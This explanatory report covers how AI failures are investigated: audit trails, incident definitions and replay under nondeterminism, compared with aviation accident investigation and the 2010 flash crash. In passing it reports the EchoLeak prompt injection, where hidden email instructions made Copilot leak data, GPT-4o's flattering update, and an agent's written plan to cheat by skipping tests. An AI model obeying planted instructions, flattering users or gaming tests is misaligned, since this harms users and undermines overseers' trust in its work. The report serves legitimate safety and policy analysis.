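# Public-private strategies for AI assurance: records, investigations and the diagnosis of AI failures

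## What it takes to find out why an AI system failed

AI assurance is the work of measuring, checking and communicating whether an AI system works as claimed, before and after it goes into use. Some of that work starts only after the system has done harm, when someone has to find out what it did, why, and what to change. Governments and private firms share this work in aviation, securities trading, cybersecurity and road transport, but they are still working out how to share it for AI.

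Hospitals, for example, have begun to use AI agents on the telephone. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending a voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In the pilot, the share of calls that went straight to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds. Similar systems already do billing and scheduling in hospitals and play a growing part in decisions about patients, according to *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026), a podcast from the health-policy research organisation KFF.

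In a hypothetical case at another hospital, a chemotherapy patient calls at two in the morning with a fever, which for that patient is an emergency. The agent files the call as a request to move an appointment and puts it in a queue that a clerk opens at eight, by which time the patient is in intensive care.

The hospital's safety officer starts investigating that morning. The officer asks for the recording of the call and the speech-recognition software's transcript, since the word "fever" may never have reached the agent. The officer also asks for the agent's instructions that night, whatever it looked up in the patient's file, the exact command that put the call in the wrong queue, and the version of the underlying model. It would help to know about recent changes, since perhaps the vendor rewrote the instructions on Tuesday because the hospital wanted fewer calls going through to nurses.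 The officer would also like to repeat the same call to the same agent many times to see whether it goes wrong every time or one time in fifty. The hospital probably holds the recording and the queue, but the rest is on other companies' servers, and some of it may be deleted in thirty days.

### Terms

The developer builds an AI system and the deployer puts it to use. Here the deployer is the hospital. A separate vendor turned the developer's model into a telephone service for the hospital.

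A log is a record a system makes automatically of events as they happen. The telephone system, the agent and the scheduling software may each keep one, but no single log shows how a feverish patient's call ended in an appointment change. The officer needs an audit trail, which is a set of linked logs complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct who or what did what, and in what order. Linking the logs depends on routine details, such as a call number that all the systems share and clocks that agree.

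An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. Many public catalogues and proposals build on the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which AI systems, through their development, use or malfunction, lead directly or indirectly to one of four harms:

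- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" when such harm is plausible but has not occurred. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a night clerk had looked at the queue at ten past two and called the patient back, the fault would have been the same, but the hospital would have had no incident to report.

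How an AI incident is defined determines which events people can learn from. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions now in use. They found that the OECD's and the European Union's cover only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of these near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

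A root cause is the condition in design, training, operation or management that someone must change to stop a failure from recurring. If an agent chooses the wrong queue for a call, the root causes might include an instruction to keep calls away from nurses, with no exception for fever, and the hospital's target that led the vendor to write it, but not the agent's choice itself.

Assurance has competing definitions. In *AI Assurance* (2024), MITRE, a nonprofit that runs six research centres for the US government, focuses on managing risk throughout a system's life. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from accounting between an audit, which mostly checks a system's results after release, and assurance, which also examines the process that produced them. On that view, the safety officer should examine the call as well as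 how the hospital and its vendor approved Tuesday's change.

### What happened, why, and who is liable

After a failure, people tend to treat three separate tasks as one. Establishing what happened means putting events in order. Explaining why it happened means finding the condition that, had it been different, would have sent the call to a nurse. Deciding who is liable is a legal judgment about duties and fault, and it may not follow from the explanation. For example, the hospital may owe the patient compensation even if only the vendor's code needs fixing.

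In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines the public advisories on it, which describe what happened but leave out the logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of the defences. Without these, outsiders cannot tell why Copilot followed the hidden commands. It may have mistaken them for the user's, or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. The two faults would probably need different repairs.

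Ezell and colleagues group possible causes into three types. System factors come from how the agent was built, such as its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a noisy line or a scheduling tool that was down. Cognitive errors are visible lapses in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking the word "fever" in the text. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. A single failure usually involves more than one type, so an investigator who stops at the cognitive error will miss the system or contextual factors behind it.

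The question of liability makes the other two harder to answer. People who expect a lawsuit speak through lawyers, and an engineer's candid early guess about the cause can later become evidence.

### Why AI makes this harder

An investigator can often trace a failure in conventional software to a faulty line of code, but an AI model's behaviour comes out of training, so there may be no such line. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter its users. The company had the training data, the change history and complete access to the model, but its explanation was still tentative. As Ezell and colleagues recount, it suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. Participants at the government summit that MITRE summarised concluded that being able to trace what a model did still has some value when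 nobody can explain the model.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and this chain of thought can be very revealing. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote down its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But the written reasoning may not show everything that drove the behaviour, so Ezell and colleagues treat it as evidence with a known weakness. For example, a note reading "caller wants to reschedule" would not establish why the agent concluded that.

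Replay tests an explanation by running the same system again under the recorded conditions, or with one condition changed. Replay is difficult with language models because their answers can vary. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the models choose each word by a weighted draw. An operator can switch the draw off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely word. Commercial models still give varying answers at that setting, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains the largest cause. Providers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chip divides up long sums. Because computers round as they add, grouping the same numbers differently gives slightly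 different totals. A tiny difference can tip a close choice between two words, and everything after that word may change. The safety officer cannot recreate the batch that contained the patient's call, because there is no way to recover the other customers' requests in it.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' behavior varies when they repeat a task. Six models from 2024 and 2025 did 19 office tasks ten times each, at a normal temperature, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. On a scale where 1 means the same tools in the same order every time, the agents averaged 0.87. The details they passed to those tools (dates, search terms, message text) overlapped less, at 0.69, and the final answers matched word for word in under 5% of comparisons. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the sequence of tools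 was stable and 61.2% where it was not, while variation in the details had no measurable effect on success. Newer models will score differently, but the results suggest that the safety officer should look first at the sequence of actions and pay little attention to the wording.

Exact replay is possible if someone prepares for it. LMSYS describes serving software that keeps the arithmetic the same regardless of how requests are batched. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a tool for testing explanations of agent failures, reports that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed produces exactly the same output each time. For models in a provider's data centre, the tool records each output and measures how often a replay matches it.

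Without replay, an investigator has to rely on reading the transcript, the full record of an agent's instructions, written reasoning, actions and the results returned to it during one run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading alone cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The paper proposes restoring the system to a moment before the failure, changing only the suspected cause and letting the system run on.

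Replaying a run from a saved state can easily go wrong. In one test, which used a scripted program in place of a model, researchers saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored five copies of each. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they departed from the original run in 9 cases when the tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when the tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator who compared the replays only with each other would have wrongly concluded that they reproduced the original run. The saved states lacked the position in the stream of random numbers, and once that was restored, every copy matched.

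Delay also makes an investigation harder. To replay a failure fairly, investigators need the same model version and surrounding software, but developers update or withdraw models on their own schedules. Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default.

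The evidence that remains after an AI failure is scattered among several parties. The developer has the model, the deployer knows the setting, the tool provider has its own error records, and the user may be the only one who knows which permissions the agent had. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), companies that already monitor agents may be unable to see the agents' downstream effects. It is also often unclear whether AI was at fault. Someone who plants instructions where an agent will read them can put a sound tool to harmful use, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of security reporting for agents, finds that AI incidents are hard to distinguish from non-AI incidents. It also raises a case that complicates liability, in which an agent correctly follows a dangerous instruction from a user who was entitled to give it.

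Hospitals already face this uncertainty. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed a small sample of 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Perhaps most importantly, 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output.

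### Why neither firms nor governments can do it alone

Firms have nearly everything an investigation needs. OpenAI, for example, can use a conversation's ID to retrieve its logs, and its engineers know how the system is built. But firms lack a good reason to share what they find. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that a firm that discloses an incident bears the harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits, including competitors. A firm investigating itself also has a conflict of interest. Outside investigators, as Kim and colleagues note, may never get the data.

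A government can compel disclosure or offer protected reporting, which limits how a report can be used against the person or firm that made it. Protected reporting matters because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. In health care, ECRI has run a confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972 and now accepts reports of AI errors, but it relies on voluntary reports.

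An agency with the legal power to demand the vendor's records would still need engineers to interpret them. The instructions, code and logs make sense mainly to the people who wrote them, and the agency could not rerun the call without the developer's help. Every report that a person must read adds to the work. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose secure access programmes, in which investigators work on the developer's premises or through a special interface with technical support. They cite the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Those tests were collaborative, but an investigation after an injury would be less so.

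### Objections to a public role

Cost is the most common complaint. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) answers that reporting is cheap compared with other forms of regulation, since a firm pays only when something goes wrong and the paperwork can grow with the severity of the event. This argument is fair for reports but weaker for records, because keeping logs costs money even when nothing goes wrong. MITRE's participants wanted the cost of assurance to match the risk of the use, which would justify fuller records for a cancer line than for a restaurant booking.

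Firms also object that an agent's instructions and code are trade secrets. This concern looks manageable. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs and basic facts in the report and holding the sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a more complete audit trail exposes more about the people in it. The recording of the call contains a name, a diagnosis and a frightened person's voice. Removing names gives only partial protection, since attackers can sometimes still identify people, as Sidhu and colleagues warn. A reasonable compromise is to keep full logs for a short period, and longer only when an incident comes to light or the setting is risky, though this will still lose evidence of harms that surface late.

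The last objection is capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An agency that relies on a handful of AI companies for data, expertise and perhaps recruits may start to see failures as those companies do. Large firms can also press for reporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Shared investigation raises the risk of capture because the agency and the companies must work closely together. One speaker at MITRE's summit suggested passing incident data through a trusted broker. This would reduce direct contact between them, but somebody would have to fund and oversee the broker.

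### Five questions for every arrangement

None of these objections rules out a public role. How serious they are depends on how an arrangement divides the work between the public and private sectors, and the answers to five questions show that division.

1. Who keeps the record? An airliner carries flight recorders whether or not the airline will like what is on them. The hospital's vendor may keep whatever it finds useful, for as long as it likes.
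2. Who may read it? The answer could be the firm alone, an investigator on request, a court, the injured patient or the public, and each step outward costs something in privacy and secrecy.
3. Who investigates? Possible answers include the firm, a public body, an outside assessor or a mixed team. It matters whether the people looking for the cause also decide on punishment.
4. Who pays? If the vendor picks and pays its own assessor, the assessor has a customer to please. Public money avoids that and depends on a legislature's patience.
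5. What protects those who report? The clerk who noticed sick people turning up in the appointments queue, the engineer who knew about Tuesday's change and the hospital itself all have something to lose by speaking. Protection can cover people, firms or both. If it is too broad, it also shelters whoever caused the harm.

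## Civil aviation: flight recorders, joint investigations and protected reports

American civil aviation has been working out answers to these questions for about sixty years. Two federal agencies do the public part of the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, approves aircraft designs and penalises violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot require them. Airlines and manufacturers hold most of the evidence and supply much of the expertise. Several American proposals for AI would copy parts of this system.

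### What the recorders capture

Large airliners carry two "black boxes", usually in the tail, which is the part most likely to survive a crash, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. It must record at least 88 kinds of measurement, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020) gives more than 1,500 for a new Boeing 737-800 and more than 2,800 for an Airbus A380.

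The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and their exchanges with cabin and ground staff. A microphone between the two pilots also picks up other sounds in the cockpit. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can estimate engine speed from the noise and time events from warning tones and clicks. The pilots' words show what they had noticed and what they meant to do, which no sensor measures. Like an AI agent's chain of thought, though, this record is incomplete, because pilots don't say everything they think.

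Both recorders have to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and a crushing load of 5,000 pounds. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, they must also withstand an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, ten hours at 260 °C and thirty days under 20,000 feet of water. An underwater beacon transmits for 90 days so that searchers can find the recorders.

Many airliners have a third device, the quick access recorder, which airlines use to monitor routine flights. No rule requires it, and it has no crash protection. The NTSB has also long wanted cockpit video. Its *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* notes that the FAA has declined to require cameras, citing privacy, security and cost among its reasons.

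### Who may read them

The airline or other operator keeps the aircraft's recorders. After an accident, it must preserve them, along with its maintenance records and internal memos, until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Under *Title 49, Part 831* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB alone decides when and how anyone extracts the data.

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1114* forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio to the public, but requires it to publish whatever parts of the written transcript it considers relevant. Under *Title 49—Transportation § 1154*, a judge may allow the recording to be used in a court case only after reviewing it in private and deciding that one side cannot have a fair trial without it. The recording then stays under seal, and nobody may use it outside that case.

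Pilots also have some protection, because the FAA may not use a voice recording to fine them or act against their licences. But it returns the recorder to the owner after an investigation, and it has no authority over what an airline then does with the audio. When the FAA proposed longer recordings, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns, including fears of leaks, discipline and prosecution. Some argued that pilots who expect their employer to listen will talk less openly in the cockpit, which would be dangerous. The FAA replied that nobody had ever reported it for misusing a recording, and that pilots should raise concerns about airlines with the airlines themselves. This reply addressed only the FAA's own conduct.

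### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the left side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The voice recorder on this aircraft kept only the last two hours of sound. A crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the sound of the accident. This aircraft was parked with its power on, so the recorder kept running and overwrote the older sound. The airline instructed crews in its manual to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, but nobody did so in time. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) reports that the surviving audio began about an hour and twenty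 minutes after the panel came off.

The loss left at least one question unanswered. The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to speak over the interphone and failed. The roar of air was an obvious reason, but investigators could not tell whether faulty equipment or a poor procedure had also contributed, and each would need a different fix.

Other evidence filled most of the gap. The flight data recorder held 68 hours of data, including the accident. In the laboratory, the NTSB found none of the damage that four securing bolts would have left around the bolt holes if they had been in place when the panel moved. Boeing's engineers estimated the forces on the panel using data from the quick access recorder, which covered the last nine flights. Their estimates helped explain how a panel without bolts could stay on through about 150 flights while creeping upwards by fractions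 of an inch.

The more important missing record was a factory form. Boeing workers had removed the bolts and opened the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets. Company procedure required them to create a removal record, but nobody did. The record would have triggered instructions for putting the bolts back and an inspection afterwards. None of the door team on duty said they knew who had opened the panel, and the NTSB never found out. It still traced the cause to Boeing's training, written procedures and supervision.

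Investigators often lose cockpit audio. The NTSB lists 22 of its investigations between June 2019 and February 2025 that were hampered by overwritten voice recordings, including the Alaska case. Ten involved runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. With a short recording time, investigators lose more evidence from near misses than from crashes, because after a near miss the aircraft keeps flying and the recorder keeps running. In July 2017, for example, an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the ground. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach.

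After that event, in 2018, the NTSB recommended recorders that keep 25 hours. International standards and European rules already required them on large aircraft built from 2021. Congress wrote the requirement into law in May 2024 and the FAA issued its rule in February 2026. The deadlines now run as follows:

- new aircraft in airline service, or designed for airlines with 30 or more seats: since 16 May 2025;
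- other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with fewer seats: from February 2027;
- lighter new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder: from February 2029;
- existing airliners: by May 2030, under the 2024 law.

Aircraft owners pay for the recorders, and the cost is small for new aircraft. The FAA estimated the extra cost of a 25-hour recorder at no more than $5,209, or $6.6 million a year across the whole fleet. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000 for the unit alone, and the FAA estimated that replacing the recorders in all 23,273 aircraft that carry one would cost roughly $582 million. The FAA left existing aircraft out of its own rule partly because of this cost.

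### How an NTSB investigation works

The NTSB has about 400 employees. Each year it investigates around 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, as the NTSB's *The Party System* explains. To handle this workload, it invites organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties", provided they can supply technical experts. The FAA is a party by law, and all others take part at the board's discretion. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* and its attached guidance set out most of the procedure.

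1. For a major accident, a "go team" sets out as soon as it can. The team for the Alaska accident left Washington the next day.
2. At a first meeting the investigator-in-charge names the parties and divides everyone into groups, each under an NTSB investigator. The Alaska investigation had seven parties: the FAA, the airline, Boeing, the fuselage maker Spirit AeroSystems, and the unions of the pilots, the flight attendants and Boeing's machinists. Separate groups took the structure, the metallurgy, the aircraft's systems, flight operations and the cabin, and a later one looked at manufacturing.
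3. Each group writes field notes, and every member signs them before going home. A member who disagrees signs too, and writes the objection into the notes.
4. The NTSB investigator who leads the group turns the notes into a factual report. The parties check it, and the NTSB puts it in a public file. The board may also hold a public hearing, as it did on the door plug in August 2024.
5. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties. A party may submit its own account of the cause, which the NTSB also publishes.
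6. Five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause and the recommendations. The NTSB (2024) notes in its post-accident guidance that they may change the draft their staff have written.

In the Alaska case this took almost eighteen months. The board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing cause and made eleven new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing.

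Lawyers and insurers cannot take part in an NTSB investigation. Everyone who represents a party, apart from government officials, signs a statement that they are there to help with safety and are not preparing for a lawsuit. They also accept that nobody may withhold relevant information. The exclusion covers lawyers for the victims' families, which can put the families at a disadvantage because taking an engine apart to examine it may spoil evidence they need. The Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* reports that courts have upheld the policy despite that complaint, reasoning that the NTSB's job is to find the probable cause and not to settle liability.

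U.S. Code section 1154 also bars anyone from using any part of the board's accident report in a suit for damages, so a jury has to decide the cause for itself. The parties sign a form acknowledging that the underlying facts can still reach a jury, and families' lawyers can obtain the factual material through freedom-of-information requests. An engineer can therefore help the NTSB without contributing to a report that could be used against their employer in such a suit, though a worried company still has reason to be careful about which facts come out.

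### Boeing as an investigator of its own aircraft

The party system puts the firm most likely to be at fault on the investigation. Boeing's engineers calculated the loads on the door plug and worked out which combinations of missing bolts would let it move. The board relied on Boeing for this modelling, but some questions suited a simpler test. The NTSB's structures group took the bolts out of the undamaged plug on the other side of the aircraft and pulled it upwards. The plug did not move at 120 pounds, the limit of the gauge, but came free when two people pulled harder.

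On 25 June 2024, during the investigation, a Boeing vice-president briefed reporters about the accident. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that the briefing had disclosed investigative information without permission and had speculated about causes. It added that some of what Boeing told the press was either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB. The latter would be more serious, because a party to an investigation must not withhold any information. Boeing had also described the investigation as a search for the person who worked on the panel, a description the NTSB called false.

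This was the board's second warning to Boeing that year. It considered removing the company as a party to the investigation but chose a lesser penalty. Boeing kept its duties as a party but lost access to information from the investigation. At the August hearing, its witnesses appeared under subpoena and it could not question other witnesses. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) added that the board would give details to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing over the earlier 737 MAX crashes.

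The sanction was well designed because Boeing kept giving the board information but stopped receiving it. The final report plainly blamed Boeing, so taking part in the investigation did not get the company a lenient finding. The episode is weaker evidence about less visible kinds of influence, because a press briefing is about the easiest breach to catch, while an engineer who steers a group away from an awkward document may leave no trace. The best protection against that is probably that the airline, the unions and the supplier also have people in the investigation, and they have little reason to accept Boeing's account if it shifts the blame to them.

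That protection doesn't extend to people outside the investigation. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a group for private pilots, complains in *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* that pilots and their representatives rarely see the evidence until the NTSB has finished, and says many critics call the process "lopsided". The same article credits the NTSB with helping to create the country's excellent safety record. J. Todd Inman, a board member who voted on the door plug report, defended the party system in an attached statement, arguing that it brings in data from many sources while the board stays independent.

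### Reporting mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power over pilots, took over the reports. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA pays for it.

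Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, with their names on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the person who sent it for details. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved, return the strip as proof of filing and add the anonymous report to a publicly searchable database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The system has received more than two million reports.

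Those who report get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish them, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. And if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it will still record it but will waive the fine or suspension, on several conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not call the person's competence into question;
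- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

This gives people a selfish reason to report promptly, but it also affects which incidents they report. A pilot who fears that a controller noticed a mistake has more reason to file than one who is sure nobody did. ASRS reports can reveal that a hazard exists, but they are a poor measure of how often it occurs, because a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more trust in the system.

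### Pooled airline data and the 83% figure

Two other programmes work with companies instead of individuals. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) was formed in the late 1990s after a run of fatal crashes. It includes airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, and has one chair from the FAA and one from industry. Its members study accidents of a given type, such as those in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, and list possible remedies. They score each remedy by how much risk it would remove and what it would cost, then voluntarily commit to the best ones. These have included cockpit warnings about terrain and changes to pilot training.

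Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) followed in 2007. It pools the data that airlines download from routine flights with their employees' safety reports and FAA records, such as radar tracks. MITRE operates it, and the participating airlines carry nearly all American airline traffic. If one airline's crews get two apparently false terrain warnings near the same airport, the airline may blame the crews or the equipment. If crews from thirty airlines get them, the approach route probably needs changing. An airline can also compare its figures with the average for all participating airlines.

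Airlines share this data on condition that analysts remove identifying details and that the FAA doesn't use it for enforcement. A joint board of government and industry decides what the analysts may study. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) reports that Warren Randolph, acting head of aviation safety at the NTSB, explained the reason for this arrangement at a meeting in November 2026. He recalled that government and industry needed trust to work together after the accidents of the 1990s, and that this trust depended on companies feeling safe from enforcement. The drawback is that passengers and independent researchers cannot check the pooled data to see whether the members are acting on it.

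Supporters usually cite an 83% fall in the risk of dying on an American commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. The FAA reasonably credits CAST's work together with new aircraft, new regulations and other activities. Their effects can't be separated, because the whole industry adopted CAST's remedies, which left no comparison group, and some of those remedies, including terrain warnings, also became law. ASIAS began near the end of the period, so it accounts for almost none of the fall.

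The exact percentage also depends on the years chosen. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that one more or less changes the figure noticeably. A drop from twelve to two is 83%, while a drop from twelve to three is 75%. The baseline came from a bad decade, and the period ended shortly before a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009. But American airlines then went almost sixteen years without another crash on that scale, which would be very hard to explain by luck. The improvement was real, and CAST plausibly deserves a good share of the credit for choosing what to fix first, though the 83% does not measure how much.

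### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA delegates much of the work of approving a new aircraft to the company that makes it. At Boeing, for example, employees examine parts of the design and certify on the FAA's behalf that those parts meet the rules. There is a practical case for this, since Boeing knows its aircraft best and the FAA has far fewer engineers. But the arrangement depends on the company telling the FAA what the agency needs to know.

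Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX, known as MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this, and the pilots' manual left the software out. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

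Within weeks of the first crash, investigators could see the bad sensor data and the repeated commands to lower the nose in the flight recorder data. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a repair there could be about fifteen more such crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash happened three months later. Boeing and the FAA, the two organisations responsible for acting, had left the aircraft in service even though the right people had read the record and the danger was known.

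Congress tightened the FAA's control over these delegated employees in 2020. The door plug accident was a failure of manufacturing, not design approval, but it involved some of the same oversight problems. The NTSB found that Boeing's procedure for recording removed parts had caused problems for at least ten years. The FAA had accepted a series of corrections that did not work, and its audit systems could not identify recurring faults. The NTSB recommended, among other things, that the FAA keep its audit records for more than five years and give its own inspectors access to them.

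### Recommendations the FAA can decline

The NTSB can subpoena evidence and publicly blame the FAA, but it cannot force the FAA to act. The FAA took more than seven years to turn the board's recommendation for 25-hour recorders into a rule, and Congress had to intervene before it did. The board has asked since 1990 for child seats to be compulsory for infants, but the FAA has always preferred to encourage their use.

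In the most serious recent case, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. The board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to keep them apart from airliners. It also found that the agency had failed to review data and to act on recommendations to move the helicopters away. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the board had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable that September. The board uses this label when the FAA disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or is too slow, so the 11 responses were not necessarily all refusals.

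The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots about those aircraft. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Reuters that it could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not indicated whether it would require the equipment.

One argument for keeping the board this weak is that it can criticise the FAA's aircraft safety rules without having to defend any of its own. If the NTSB could issue orders, it would have to weigh the cost of each one, as the FAA does with its rules, and it would end up investigating accidents that its own orders had failed to prevent. Without that power, though, a good investigation may change nothing unless the regulator or Congress agrees with its findings.

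In this case both were waiting. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in July that the agency could move ahead on ADS-B In without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The Senate had passed one bill unanimously the previous December, but it fell one vote short in the House. The House passed a different bill in April, 396 to 10. In mid-September, Homendy and some of the victims' families were preparing to ask Congress again.

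## American stock markets: a national audit trail of every order

Air accident investigators usually start with two recorders from one aircraft, but the evidence about a collapse in share prices is spread across every exchange and broker that handled an order. For a long time, American regulators had no single record that combined this evidence. One was completed twelve years after the rule that required it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading in shares and options, now proposes to take over the record from the exchanges.

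### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell to about 9% below the previous day's close. Most of the drop came within half an hour, and prices recovered much of it almost as quickly. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their level moments earlier, including some at a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

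The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date). The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared within twelve days, but the full report did not come out until 30 September.

The full report's explanation began with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded on a single exchange in Chicago. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

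High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster as real buyers became scarce. The fall in the E-mini ended after the exchange's safeguards paused trading for five seconds. By then many firms had stopped automated trading in individual shares, so some orders traded against placeholder quotes as low as a penny.

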